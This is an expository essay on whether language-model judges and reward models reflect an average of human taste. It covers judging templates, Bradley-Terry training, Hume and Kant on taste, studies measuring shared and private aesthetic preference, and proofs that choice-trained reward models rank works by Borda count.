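# Do Language Models Judge Taste by the Human Average? Pretraining Bias in Subjective Evaluation

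## Model judges and the claim that they average human taste

A model judge is a language model, sometimes one that also takes images or audio, that scores a piece of work or picks the better of two. Companies and researchers use model judges where human readers would take too long or cost too much, and they now use them for stories, poems, pictures and designs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn language models into assistants, Lambert (2025) asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in rhyming couplets and ended on love and grace. The other rhymed more loosely and played on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. Nobody can check which poem is better the way they can check who the president of the United States is, but a model judge given both will still pick one.

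A common explanation is that a model judge's verdict averages the human preferences in its training data, weighted toward the people whose preferences appear more often. Whether this is right depends on how judges work and what they learn in training.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment, where the model scores one response, from pairwise comparison, where it chooses between two. It describes approximating human preferences as a key objective of model judging. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, uses direct assessment, with a model judge scoring each poem from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including sound and imagery.

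For pairwise comparison, Lambert reprints a template from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The template tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore the length and order of the answers, and end with A, B or a tie. It doesn't specify whose idea of creativity to use. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried several templates that differ on this point in *LitBench*, a collection of story pairs from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. One directs the judge to imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. Another asks it to predict which story would get more upvotes from Reddit users. The second task has a correct answer, unlike the first, and a reader who prefers one story can still predict that the other will get more upvotes.

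A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a judge about to answer "A" or "B" has a probability for each. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, read these probabilities directly. They show the model two stories, end the prompt just before the answer letter, and record how the probability divides between A and B. Then they swap the stories and average the results, because some judges lean towards one position whichever story is in it. If one story gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its score is 0.7. The usual practice is to take only the most probable answer, which discards this information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares that practice with methods that use the whole distribution.

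A reward model gives a number and no written verdict. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, r. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

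P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators, describes this as moving the predicted win probabilities towards the human win rates in the data. If 70 of 100 labels favour the couplets, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. That figure preserves the 70–30 split but not who gave the 30 minority labels.

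Developers use reward models mostly to train other models. The model being trained writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any preference in the reward model can therefore spread to the models trained on its scores.

### What the training stages contribute

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web text.

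Web text contains many expressions of taste, including reviews, fan forum posts, prize citations, vote counts and arguments about endings. To predict this text well, a model has to learn who tends to praise what, and use context to predict whose taste comes next. For example, the words that follow "as a lifelong reader of sonnets" differ from those that follow a teenager's comment on fan fiction. Pretraining therefore enables a model to imitate many tastes, but it is not obvious that it also gives the model one blended taste.

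Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from ranked pairs of answers, either through a reward model or, in direct preference optimization, from the pairs themselves. Many developers also train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but poetry doesn't naturally fit this stage. Preference training bears most directly on taste, since Lambert describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to measure.

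The labels for that stage come partly from professional workers, who follow the developer's detailed instructions, and partly from other language models. Lambert notes that the exact mix used for the latest models is unknown. So some of what a judge learns as human preference may be an earlier model's prediction of it.

How much each stage contributes is disputed. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. If so, a judge's taste would come largely from pretraining. Lambert thinks the theory fits light post-training better than the compute-intensive kind now common at leading companies. The same issue arises for reward models, which also start from a base model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines what they carry over from it. An inherited bias is a systematic preference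 that a judge gets from its training data or its base model.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the common explanation runs as follows.

1. Taste has no single correct answer.
2. Training data record the preferences of many people.
3. A judge that gives one verdict must combine those preferences.
4. The people in the record are not a fair sample of humanity.

Therefore the judge's verdict is a skewed average of human taste.

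The first premise has long been proverbial. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, quotes the French version, which holds that tastes and colours are not up for debate. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more careful definition, calling a judgement subjective when no unique objective truth settles it. They add that disagreement alone does not prove subjectivity, since people also disagree about facts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) attribute the subjectivity of creativity to the observer, whose knowledge, skill and preferences shape the response. None of this makes taste arbitrary. Fein and colleagues cite literary canons as a sign that preferences converge, and researchers can divide people's ratings into a part that raters share and a part particular to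 each rater. The larger the shared part, the less the first premise supports the rest of the argument.

On the second premise, Fein and colleagues observe that language models lack the emotion and shared experience behind human judgement, but do have human preferences in aggregate. Yet a recorded preference may not be a real one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the problem of non-attitudes, answers that people give on matters where they hold no settled view. A labeller who is indifferent between the two goldfish poems still has to click on one. If researchers check a judge against human data made up of such clicks, close agreement proves little. Lambert adds that paid labellers may be following the developer's instructions rather than their own taste.

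The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the least precise. The premise has a clear basis for reward models. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into a single number, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) puts the assumption that one reward model can capture a universal set of preferences under the heading "Tyranny of the Average". But averaging is only one way to combine preferences. A majority vote combines them, and so does a rule that counts one group's opinion ten times. Establishing which kind of combination reward-model training performs takes a theorem about voting rules. A model judge that works from a prompt may not need to combine preferences at all. The Reddit template, for example, specifies one audience and has the judge predict that audience's preferences.

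On the fourth premise, Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and they accept that their benchmark reflects the consensus of those groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "Silicon Valley default" for the preferences that developers build in when they treat values as uniform. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which covers writing preferences across cultures, proposes that models also encode biases specific to each language from their training data. However, an unrepresentative sample skews the verdict only where the missing people would have chosen differently.

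The argument also needs a fifth premise, rarely stated by its proponents, that only the recorded preferences affect the verdict. Training might also give a judge biases that don't come from human taste, such as favouring whichever response appears first or text that is easy for the model to predict. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) raised an early version of this doubt when they asked whether a judge applies the criteria in its prompt or favours text that resembles its fine-tuning data. To the extent that such biases determine the verdict, it is not an average of human preferences.

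### Three rival hypotheses

Those gaps leave three accounts of what a judge's verdicts track.

The most favourable view of model judges is that they track the general human average. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) makes a similar claim, that a strong judge with a good prompt matches the human consensus about as well as individual human raters do, or better. If judges do track the average, their ratings should follow the mean rating of a broad sample of people, and their errors should not correlate with any particular group's taste.

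The second hypothesis, the conclusion of the four-premise argument, is that the judge's verdicts track the average of some groups. If so, its ratings should fit some countries, education levels, age groups or languages better than others, and the groups they fit better should be those that supplied more of the data.

On the third hypothesis, the judge has preferences that match no human population. An early example is *your llm judge may be biased*, an Alignment Forum post about a Llama 2 model that labelled film reviews "(B)" almost regardless of what "(B)" stood for, a preference no human audience shares. *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026) examines whether models from different developers share aesthetic preferences about K-pop, in sound and in image. Agreement among models could come from a taste peculiar to machines, or equally from overlapping training data, which would fit the second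 hypothesis instead.

Distinguishing the first two accounts requires contested items, meaning works or pairs on which human raters disagree strongly. When nearly everyone agrees, every group's average matches the general average. To test the third account, researchers can change a feature that readers would ignore and check whether the verdict changes. More than one account can be true of the same judge. It might follow educated English speakers on most pairs but, when two poems are close, choose by the order in which they are presented.

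### What a judge could be meant to match

Whether averaging human taste is a fault depends on what the judge is meant to match. That could be the population mean, expert opinion, one person's taste, or the whole distribution of opinion, and a judge that matches one of these well can match another badly.

A streaming service that wants one cover image for all its subscribers has reason to want a judge that reflects their average taste. The organizers of a poetry prize would rather have one that agrees with experienced poets, though expert opinion is more expensive to collect. Someone choosing a novel for the weekend wants only a prediction of their own response. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat predicting an individual's response as a separate problem, because accurately predicting one user's choices does not show that a system represents disagreement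 in a population.

The whole distribution is the most demanding target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism, which requires the model's spread of answers to match that of a stated population. If 60% of readers prefer the couplets (option A), this judge should return 60%, whereas a judge of the majority's choice should return A. The probability that a judge assigns to A may reflect only the model's own uncertainty, rather than the share of readers who prefer A. Even a perfect overall match can hide large errors about groups within the population. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one of which prefers one option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still reports the correct overall split of 50–50.

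The word "bias" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. In the statistical sense, a bias is a systematic tendency to favour one kind of thing. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for choices such as which of two baby names a model picks, and states that it does not imply an error. In the moral sense, a bias is a tendency that unfairly puts some people at a disadvantage. A preference for names that begin with a vowel is a statistical bias but seldom a moral one. A judge that marks down stories in a regional dialect may be unfair to their writers even if its ratings exactly match the public's average, because the public may hold the same prejudice.

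Most of the evidence uses one of two measures. Correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't detect a constant difference, so a judge that gives every story two points more than human readers do still correlates perfectly with them. Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same work as the human label, and random guessing would give about 50%. But when readers split 60 to 40 on a pair, agreement depends on whether the label is the majority's choice or one reader's.

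## How far people agree about beauty and quality

The best score a judge can get on either measure depends on how much people agree. Philosophers argued about this agreement long before psychologists measured it, and two eighteenth-century positions imply different things about what a judge should match.

### Hume's critics and Kant's demand

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, accepts that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, but denies that this makes all tastes equal. He thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as wrong as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife. His standard is the "joint verdict" of good critics, people of sound sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and put prejudice aside. He thinks such people are rare. To illustrate fine perception, he retells a story from *Don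 Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

On this view, the target should be expert opinion rather than a popular average, because most people can't detect the subtle qualities that experts can. Hume admits that true critics are hard to tell from pretenders, but he treats this as a question of fact that people can argue about with evidence. He also accepts that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, and no standard can decide between the two. In such cases, the individual reader's response is a more sensible target than expert opinion.

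The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, separates the beautiful from the merely pleasant. A person who calls a flower beautiful claims everyone's agreement, but a person who enjoys its smell does not, since the same smell gives somebody else a headache. Yet nothing can prove the claim about beauty, and Kant writes that its validity does not rest on "a collection of votes". If a reader dislikes a poem, neither a hundred voices praising it nor a critic's rules will make him find it beautiful.

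Kant adds that a generalization reached by comparing people's responses, such as "all tulips are beautiful", is a logical judgement and no longer one of taste. By that reasoning, a model judge that predicts human ratings is making a factual estimate about the people whose ratings it predicts. Kant therefore gives no reason to treat the population mean, expert opinion, one person's taste or the whole distribution of ratings as the correct taste. A developer who followed him would choose among these according to the model judge's purpose, and wouldn't present a high score as proof that a poem is beautiful.

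### Separating shared taste from private taste

Neither philosopher measured how much people's tastes overlap. Suppose that 50 people each rate 100 paintings from 1 to 7. Their ratings differ partly because some paintings appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. Some raters are also more generous than others. A particular rater may like a particular painting more than its popularity and her own generosity would predict. Finally, the same rater may give the same painting a different score on another day. Written out, each rating is a sum:

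rating = overall mean + painting + rater + (rater × painting) + error

Variance decomposition estimates how much each term contributes to the total variance, the usual measure of how spread out numbers are. Shared taste is the variance of the painting term, V(painting). Private taste is the variance of the interaction, V(rater × painting), which is large when people rank the paintings differently.

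To separate private taste from error, researchers need each person to rate everything twice. If a painting averages 3 and a woman who rates about as generously as everyone else gives it a 6, she may love it or she may have been in a good mood. A second 6 a week later suggests she loves it, while a 3 suggests the first score was error.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, summarize the result with a beholder index, which the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced in 2006:

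beholder index = V(rater × painting) / [V(rater × painting) + V(painting)]

The index runs from 0, when all stable preferences among the works are shared, to 1, when they are all private. The formula leaves out error and the raters' general generosity. A second version adds V(rater) to both the top and the bottom, on the assumption that a generous rater really likes the works more. That assumption is hard to check. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) points out that two people can score faces at different levels and still rank them identically, perhaps because they use the scale differently.

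### Abstract art and faces

Leder's team applied the method to 95 heterosexual women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology undergraduates at the University of Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 photographs of men's faces for attractiveness. In each session they first saw every image for two seconds, to get a sense of the range, then saw each again for five seconds and rated it from 1 to 7. They repeated the task a week later.

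The choice of images affects the index. If all the paintings were about equally appealing, people would have little to agree on, and the role of private taste would look larger than it is. The researchers therefore ran pre-tests and picked artworks and faces that ranged from less to more liked. They also picked artworks that laypeople were unlikely to know.

About half the women rated the images by their personal taste. The others had to ignore their own taste and rate each image as people in general would. The estimated variances below omit small terms for the session.

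| Source of variance | Art, own taste | Art, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
| Rater × image (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Rater (generosity) | 0.380 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

When the women followed their own taste, about three quarters of their stable preferences among abstract artworks were private, compared with a little over a third for faces. The second version of the index gives 0.79 for the artworks and 0.44 for faces. Leder and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, because they knew of no sound way to do so, but their first figure for faces closely matches the 0.37 that Hönekopp had found for women judging men.

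The other half of the experiment tested whether people know what others like. For faces, they largely do. When the women were asked to rate faces as others would, they agreed more with each other than the own-taste group did, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98. For abstract art, the shared component of the ratings did not grow. The part due to private taste shrank, but error grew, and the two groups' averages correlated at only 0.64. The women had little idea of the common taste in abstract art, perhaps because there was little common taste. Some prompts give model judges a similar task, such as the *LitBench* template, which asks which story Reddit users would upvote.

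### The agreement ceiling

The same variances give an agreement ceiling, the highest correlation that a judge can reach with one person's ratings, given what it knows. Take a judge that knows the true average rating of every artwork, as if an unlimited number of similar women had rated it, but knows nothing about the individual. One woman's ratings vary across the artworks because of shared taste (0.460), private taste (1.342) and error (0.653), which add up to 2.455. Her generosity raises or lowers all her ratings together, so it has no effect on a correlation. The judge can follow only the shared part, and its correlation with her ratings is the square root of that part's share of the total:

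- abstract art: √(0.460 / 2.455) ≈ 0.43
- faces: √(1.179 / 2.336) ≈ 0.71

If the judge also knew the woman's private taste, that variance would move to the top of the fraction:

- abstract art: √(1.802 / 2.455) ≈ 0.86
- faces: √(1.856 / 2.336) ≈ 0.89

Error accounts for the rest. On average, a woman's ratings in the two sessions correlated at 0.71 for art and 0.80 for faces. Both sets of ratings contain error, so a judge that knew her taste perfectly would predict her later ratings better than her earlier ones do.

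A judge that knows only the population mean can therefore do little better than a correlation of 0.4 with one person's ratings of abstract art, but 0.4 is poor for a judge that is supposed to know that person's taste. For faces, 0.4 would be well below the best either judge could achieve.

Many tests of model judges report percentage agreement on pairs rather than correlations. If ratings follow a bell curve and there are no ties, a judge whose scores correlate at r with a person's ratings picks the same work as that person from a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A judge that based its scores only on average ratings would agree with one woman on about 64% of pairs of artworks and 75% of pairs of faces. If it also accounted for her private taste, those figures would rise to about 83% and 85%.

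Other data give similar ceilings for art, though the value depends on the images and the raters. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed the LAPIS dataset, in which more than 550 people rated figurative and abstract artworks. An artwork's average rating predicted one person's ratings with a correlation of 0.436. When Higashi kept only 129 of the raters, the correlation dropped to 0.313, as expected when each average comes from fewer people. On the full data, a model that also had 100 of the person's own ratings reached 0.575, so some private taste can be learned.

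Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated a similar figure from an earlier study by Edward Vessel and colleagues. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's was 0.31 for artworks, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.85 for faces. The figure for faces is well above the Vienna ceiling of 0.71, so a ceiling calculated from one set of images shouldn't be applied to another.

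### Reliable averages and contested items

Leder and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for the average ratings of the artworks. Alpha estimates how closely these averages would match those from another group of similar people, and 0.92 is high. But the ratings of any two women correlated at only about 0.2.

Both figures can be right because averaging cancels private taste. One woman's fondness for a painting offsets another's dislike of it, and errors cancel in the same way, while the shared part remains. If two raters correlate at r on average, the reliability of an average over k raters is

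reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r = 0.2, one rater has a reliability of 0.2, five raters reach 0.56, and 47 raters, about the size of each group in Vienna, reach 0.92. The high alpha therefore comes from the size of the panel. A model judge could correlate at 0.9 with such averages and still correlate at no more than 0.43 with the individual women whose ratings were averaged.

An average also hides which works are contested. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, looked for images with the same average beauty but different amounts of disagreement. A bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef all averaged between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale, with ratings clustered at the low and high ends. A bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house averaged about the same, but most of their ratings were in the middle.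 The researchers picked these images for their extreme spreads, and the difference shrank but didn't disappear when new people rated them. A judge that returns 3.7 for both the tacos and the farm matches the population mean but doesn't show that people are divided about the tacos and mostly indifferent to the farm.

*Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) describes the same problem in stories. Readers agreed closely about stories with an average creativity rating above 5.5, and disagreed much more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. This is partly arithmetic, since a story can't average near the top of the scale unless almost everyone rates it highly. Still, a story may average 4.5 either because readers found it middling or because they split over it.

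Higashi also examined how people disagree. Raters might value the same qualities to different degrees, or some might prefer what the majority dislikes. For faces, Higashi found almost entirely differences of degree. For the LAPIS artworks, preferences varied continuously from figurative to abstract, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole. These raters were at the far end of that range rather than in a separate group. A judge that tracks the population mean would often be wrong about the direction of these raters' preferences as well as their strength.

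This spread was narrower when 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks. Far fewer of them had preferences that ran against those of their own group. Higashi could not tell whether the difference came from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale.

### What people agree about most

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings from two samples of Australian twins, with 1,547 and 1,231 people. Both samples rated photographs of scenes and faces, and the first also rated abstract images. People agreed most about scenes and least about abstract images, with differences between individuals making up 35% of the variance for scenes, 44% for faces and 69% for abstract images. These percentages include both private taste and how generously each person rates overall.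 In the Vienna study, the same two components made up 36% of the variance for faces and 60% for abstract art, so the two studies broadly agree.

Whether people agree more about scenes or faces is less certain. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (Starr, 2023) cites the study by Vessel's team, in which shared taste accounted for 66% of the repeatable variance for faces, 29% for landscapes and 8% for artworks. The twin study found more agreement on scenes than on faces, and the choice of images may explain the difference. Its scenes included construction sites and classrooms, and people agree more when a set mixes bleak scenes with attractive ones. Agreement was lowest for abstract images in the twin study and for artworks in Vessel's.

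One explanation is that people's shared standards are innate and their differences come from culture. Bruder and colleagues tested a version of this idea with voices. They asked 62 people to rate 22 trained singers, who performed the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias and also spoke the words. People agreed about equally on lullabies and opera, and less on pop, although the researchers had expected the most agreement on lullabies, which are found in cultures everywhere, and the least on opera. Preferences varied widely from person to person in every style.

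The twin study also measured each person's taste-typicality, which is the correlation between their ratings and the average ratings of everyone else except their twin. A judge that tracks the average would serve someone with high typicality well. Bignardi and colleagues compared identical with fraternal twins and attributed about a third of the variation in typicality for scenes and faces to genetic differences. For abstract images, they found no genetic contribution but did find an effect of the twins' shared environment.

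How typical a person's taste is in one domain is a weak predictor of how typical it is in another. Typicality for faces and for abstract images was almost uncorrelated, so a person with conventional taste in faces may have unusual taste in abstract images. Two people with equally atypical taste can also disagree with each other, which makes "people with unusual taste" a poor group to build a single judge for.

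How much people agree depends on the quality they are judging as well as the object. Albohn and colleagues had 99 people judge 120 neutral faces. Differences between the faces accounted for about 60% of the reliable variance in ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked, but under 4% in ratings of how trustworthy it looked. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which collects published figures on human agreement, reports a similar gap for jokes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.52 on how offensive jokes were and only 0.12 on how funny they were. The highest agreement with people that a judge can reach may therefore differ for each quality it scores.

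People agree less about designs once the obvious faults are gone. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) reports high agreement about illegible text and broken layouts, but rankings of technically competent designs depended more on personal taste. This fits Hume's remark that people accept the equality of tastes only when the works being compared are close in quality. A benchmark for model judges that includes many obviously flawed works will therefore produce high agreement without showing much about taste.

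### Stories and chatbot answers

Most of this research uses pictures, which people can rate in seconds. Fewer studies use writing, and they also find that individual readers agree weakly with each other.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, each with two answers, and recruited 106 people in the United States to rate the answers from 1 to 100. Some read the answers and others heard them in a synthetic voice. Excluding 12 people who failed an attention check left 94. The researchers estimated how much of the variance in individual ratings came from the answers themselves, using the intraclass correlation. For a single rater, it was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.738 for text and 0.806 for audio.

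As before, the square root gives the ceiling for a judge that knows only the true averages, about 0.49 for text and 0.56 for audio. Both figures are slightly too low, because the intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement when some raters give higher scores overall than others. They fall between the Vienna ceilings for abstract art and faces.

Although the averages were reliable, they often ranked the same two answers differently in text and in audio. The answer with the higher average in text also had the higher average in audio for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Many pairs probably had similar averages, since agreement between the formats rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner. Even so, people's preference between two answers can depend on whether they read or listen to them.

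The figures are lower for literary writing. In *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring the creativity of short Persian literary texts, the average of five raters had a reliability ranging from 0.395 for originality to 0.557 for elaboration. The formula for averages implies a reliability of about 0.12 to 0.20 for one rater, no better than for abstract art in Vienna. Five raters are too few to measure the average well, so part of any gap between a judge and these averages would come from error in the human scores. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* also lists a study of 1,056 stories in which ratings of empathy had a reliability of only 0.34 even after averaging.

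Broukhim's participants rated each answer only once, so their disagreements mix private taste with inconsistency in each person's own ratings. Low agreement about writing therefore doesn't prove that taste in writing is mostly private. To separate taste from inconsistency, readers would have to rate the same texts again later, as the women in Vienna did with paintings. The difference matters for a model that judges writing for one reader, because it can learn that reader's stable preferences but not passing moods.

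### Who the raters were

The calculated ceilings come from about half of 95 young women, mostly students at one university, who looked at unfamiliar abstract art and men's faces. A broader group might share less taste, which would lower the ceiling for a judge that knows only the average. The ceiling might be higher for famous paintings, since Leder and colleagues think it plausible that people share more of their taste in well-known works. Preferences that held over the one-week interval may not last for years.

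The twin samples were larger and older, but all the twins came from one country. Bignardi and colleagues also excluded anyone whose repeated ratings of the same images correlated below 0.5, which makes the measurements less noisy but leaves out the people who are hardest to predict. Broukhim and colleagues studied only people in the United States, and removed offensive or distressing material on which they might have disagreed more.

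None of these samples tests Hume's claim about experts. The women in Vienna answered about a third of the questions correctly on a short art quiz, and the researchers classed them all as non-experts. Practised critics might agree more than these women did, or they might have more developed and more divergent tastes. A prize committee that wants a judge to match experts would have to measure agreement among experts separately.

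## What the mathematics of pooling preferences implies

A judge that gives a poem one score can combine readers' opinions in several ways. For a reward model, the method depends on the training objective. For a model judge, it also depends on how the developer gets a score from its output. Different methods can produce different rankings of the same poems.

### Mean, mode and Borda count

Suppose ten readers rate a poem from 1 to 7. Three give it 1, three give it 2 and four give it 7. A developer who trains a model to predict such ratings usually minimizes the squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the model's score s and each rating y:

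(s − y₁)² + (s − y₂)² + … + (s − yₙ)²

The sum is smallest when s is the mean, (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n, which is 3.7 here, although no reader gave a rating near that.

The mode is the value with the highest probability:

mode = the k for which P(k) is largest

The mode of the ten readers' scores is 7, although six of them disliked the poem. A developer who uses a model judge's most probable score also takes a mode. In that case, P(k) is the probability that the model assigns to score k.

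Most reward models learn from choices between two works, so they have no ratings to average. For choices, the relevant quantity is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda:

Borda(a) = [p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, bₙ)] / n

Here p(a, b) is the share of readers who prefer a to b. The sum runs over all n works in the set, and a work's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The Borda count is therefore a work's average win rate. It also equals the work's average percentile in readers' personal rankings, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Because it averages ranks, it doesn't reflect how strongly readers feel.

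### Why training on choices produces a Borda count

Training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula means minimizing this loss over all recorded choices:

loss = −Σ log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser))]

The formula gives each work one score for everybody and treats disagreement as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what happens when the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as a labeller's identity, her mood or her idea of what "better" means. In the Vienna study's terms, private taste and error would both be hidden context for a reward model whose only input is the work.

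Their Theorem 3.1 states that if the scores r minimize the loss, then for any two works a and b

r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

The proof depends on what is true at the minimum, where no small change to any score reduces the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores that the full proof includes, this requires every work's predicted wins to add up to its actual wins:

Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

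The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by n. The left-hand side rises with r_a, because a higher score improves a work's predicted chances against every rival, so a work with more actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

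The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give every work any score at all.

### Four poems and three groups of readers

Take four poems and three equal groups of readers, named here after their favourite poems:

- the A group ranks them A > B > C > D
- the C group ranks them C > B > D > A
- the D group ranks them D > B > A > C

Each row of the table gives the share of readers who prefer that poem to each of the others.

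| Poem | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| B | 2/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| D | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 4/3 |

B ranks first even though it is nobody's first choice. An editor with room for one poem could defend printing B, since two thirds of readers prefer it to any given rival. A service that recommends poems to individuals would do badly with the same ranking, because it would never put a reader's favourite at the top.

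Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency. The Borda count rewards broadly acceptable works and marks down polarizing ones, and its critics object that it can favour bland works over distinctive ones. If reward models do score safe writing higher, the arithmetic of pooling could be part of the reason, even if no labeller likes blandness.

Now let the groups differ in size, and write a, c and d for their shares of the labels. The totals become

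- A: 3a + d
- B: 2
- C: a + 3c
- D: c + 3d

B's total doesn't depend on how many labels each group supplies, because every group ranks it second. Suppose the three groups are equally common in the population, but the A group supplies 70% of the labels and the others 15% each. A's total rises to 2.25 and A wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

With the other two groups equal, however, A overtakes B only when the A group supplies more than 60% of the labels. An unrepresentative sample matters most where works are close, so smaller skews still affect the poems that were tied. At 40%, B still leads, but the three poems tied below it now rank A, C, D, as the A group ranks them.

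When the A group supplies between 50% and 60% of the labels, the Borda winner is not the majority's choice. At 55%, for example, a majority prefers A to every other poem, but B has the higher Borda score, 2 to 1.875. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks works by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A comes first. Without this step, the A group could still make A win by ranking B last, which would lower B's score to 0.9. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive to misreport preferences as a weakness of training that follows the Borda count.

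### When the mean and the Borda count disagree

The four-poem example uses only rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct another in which people also differ in how much they like each option. If the options are poems, 60% of readers value the first at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second, 90% give 3 and the rest give 1. Everyone gives the third 2. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of readers prefer the first poem to each of the others. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33. The second poem has the highest count because 90% of readers prefer it to the third, so a reward model trained on readers' choices would rank it highest.

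The two rankings agree if individual deviations from the mean are independent from work to work and follow the same distribution for every work, and if that distribution has a reasonably ordinary shape. In matters of taste, the spread often differs between works. In the study by Pombo and colleagues, for example, people disagreed far more about the tacos than about the farm.

A better training method cannot always recover the mean from choices either. Suppose every reader values one poem at 0. In one population, half the readers value a second poem at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between the two poems, so their choices are identical even though the second poem has the higher mean in one population and the lower mean in the other.

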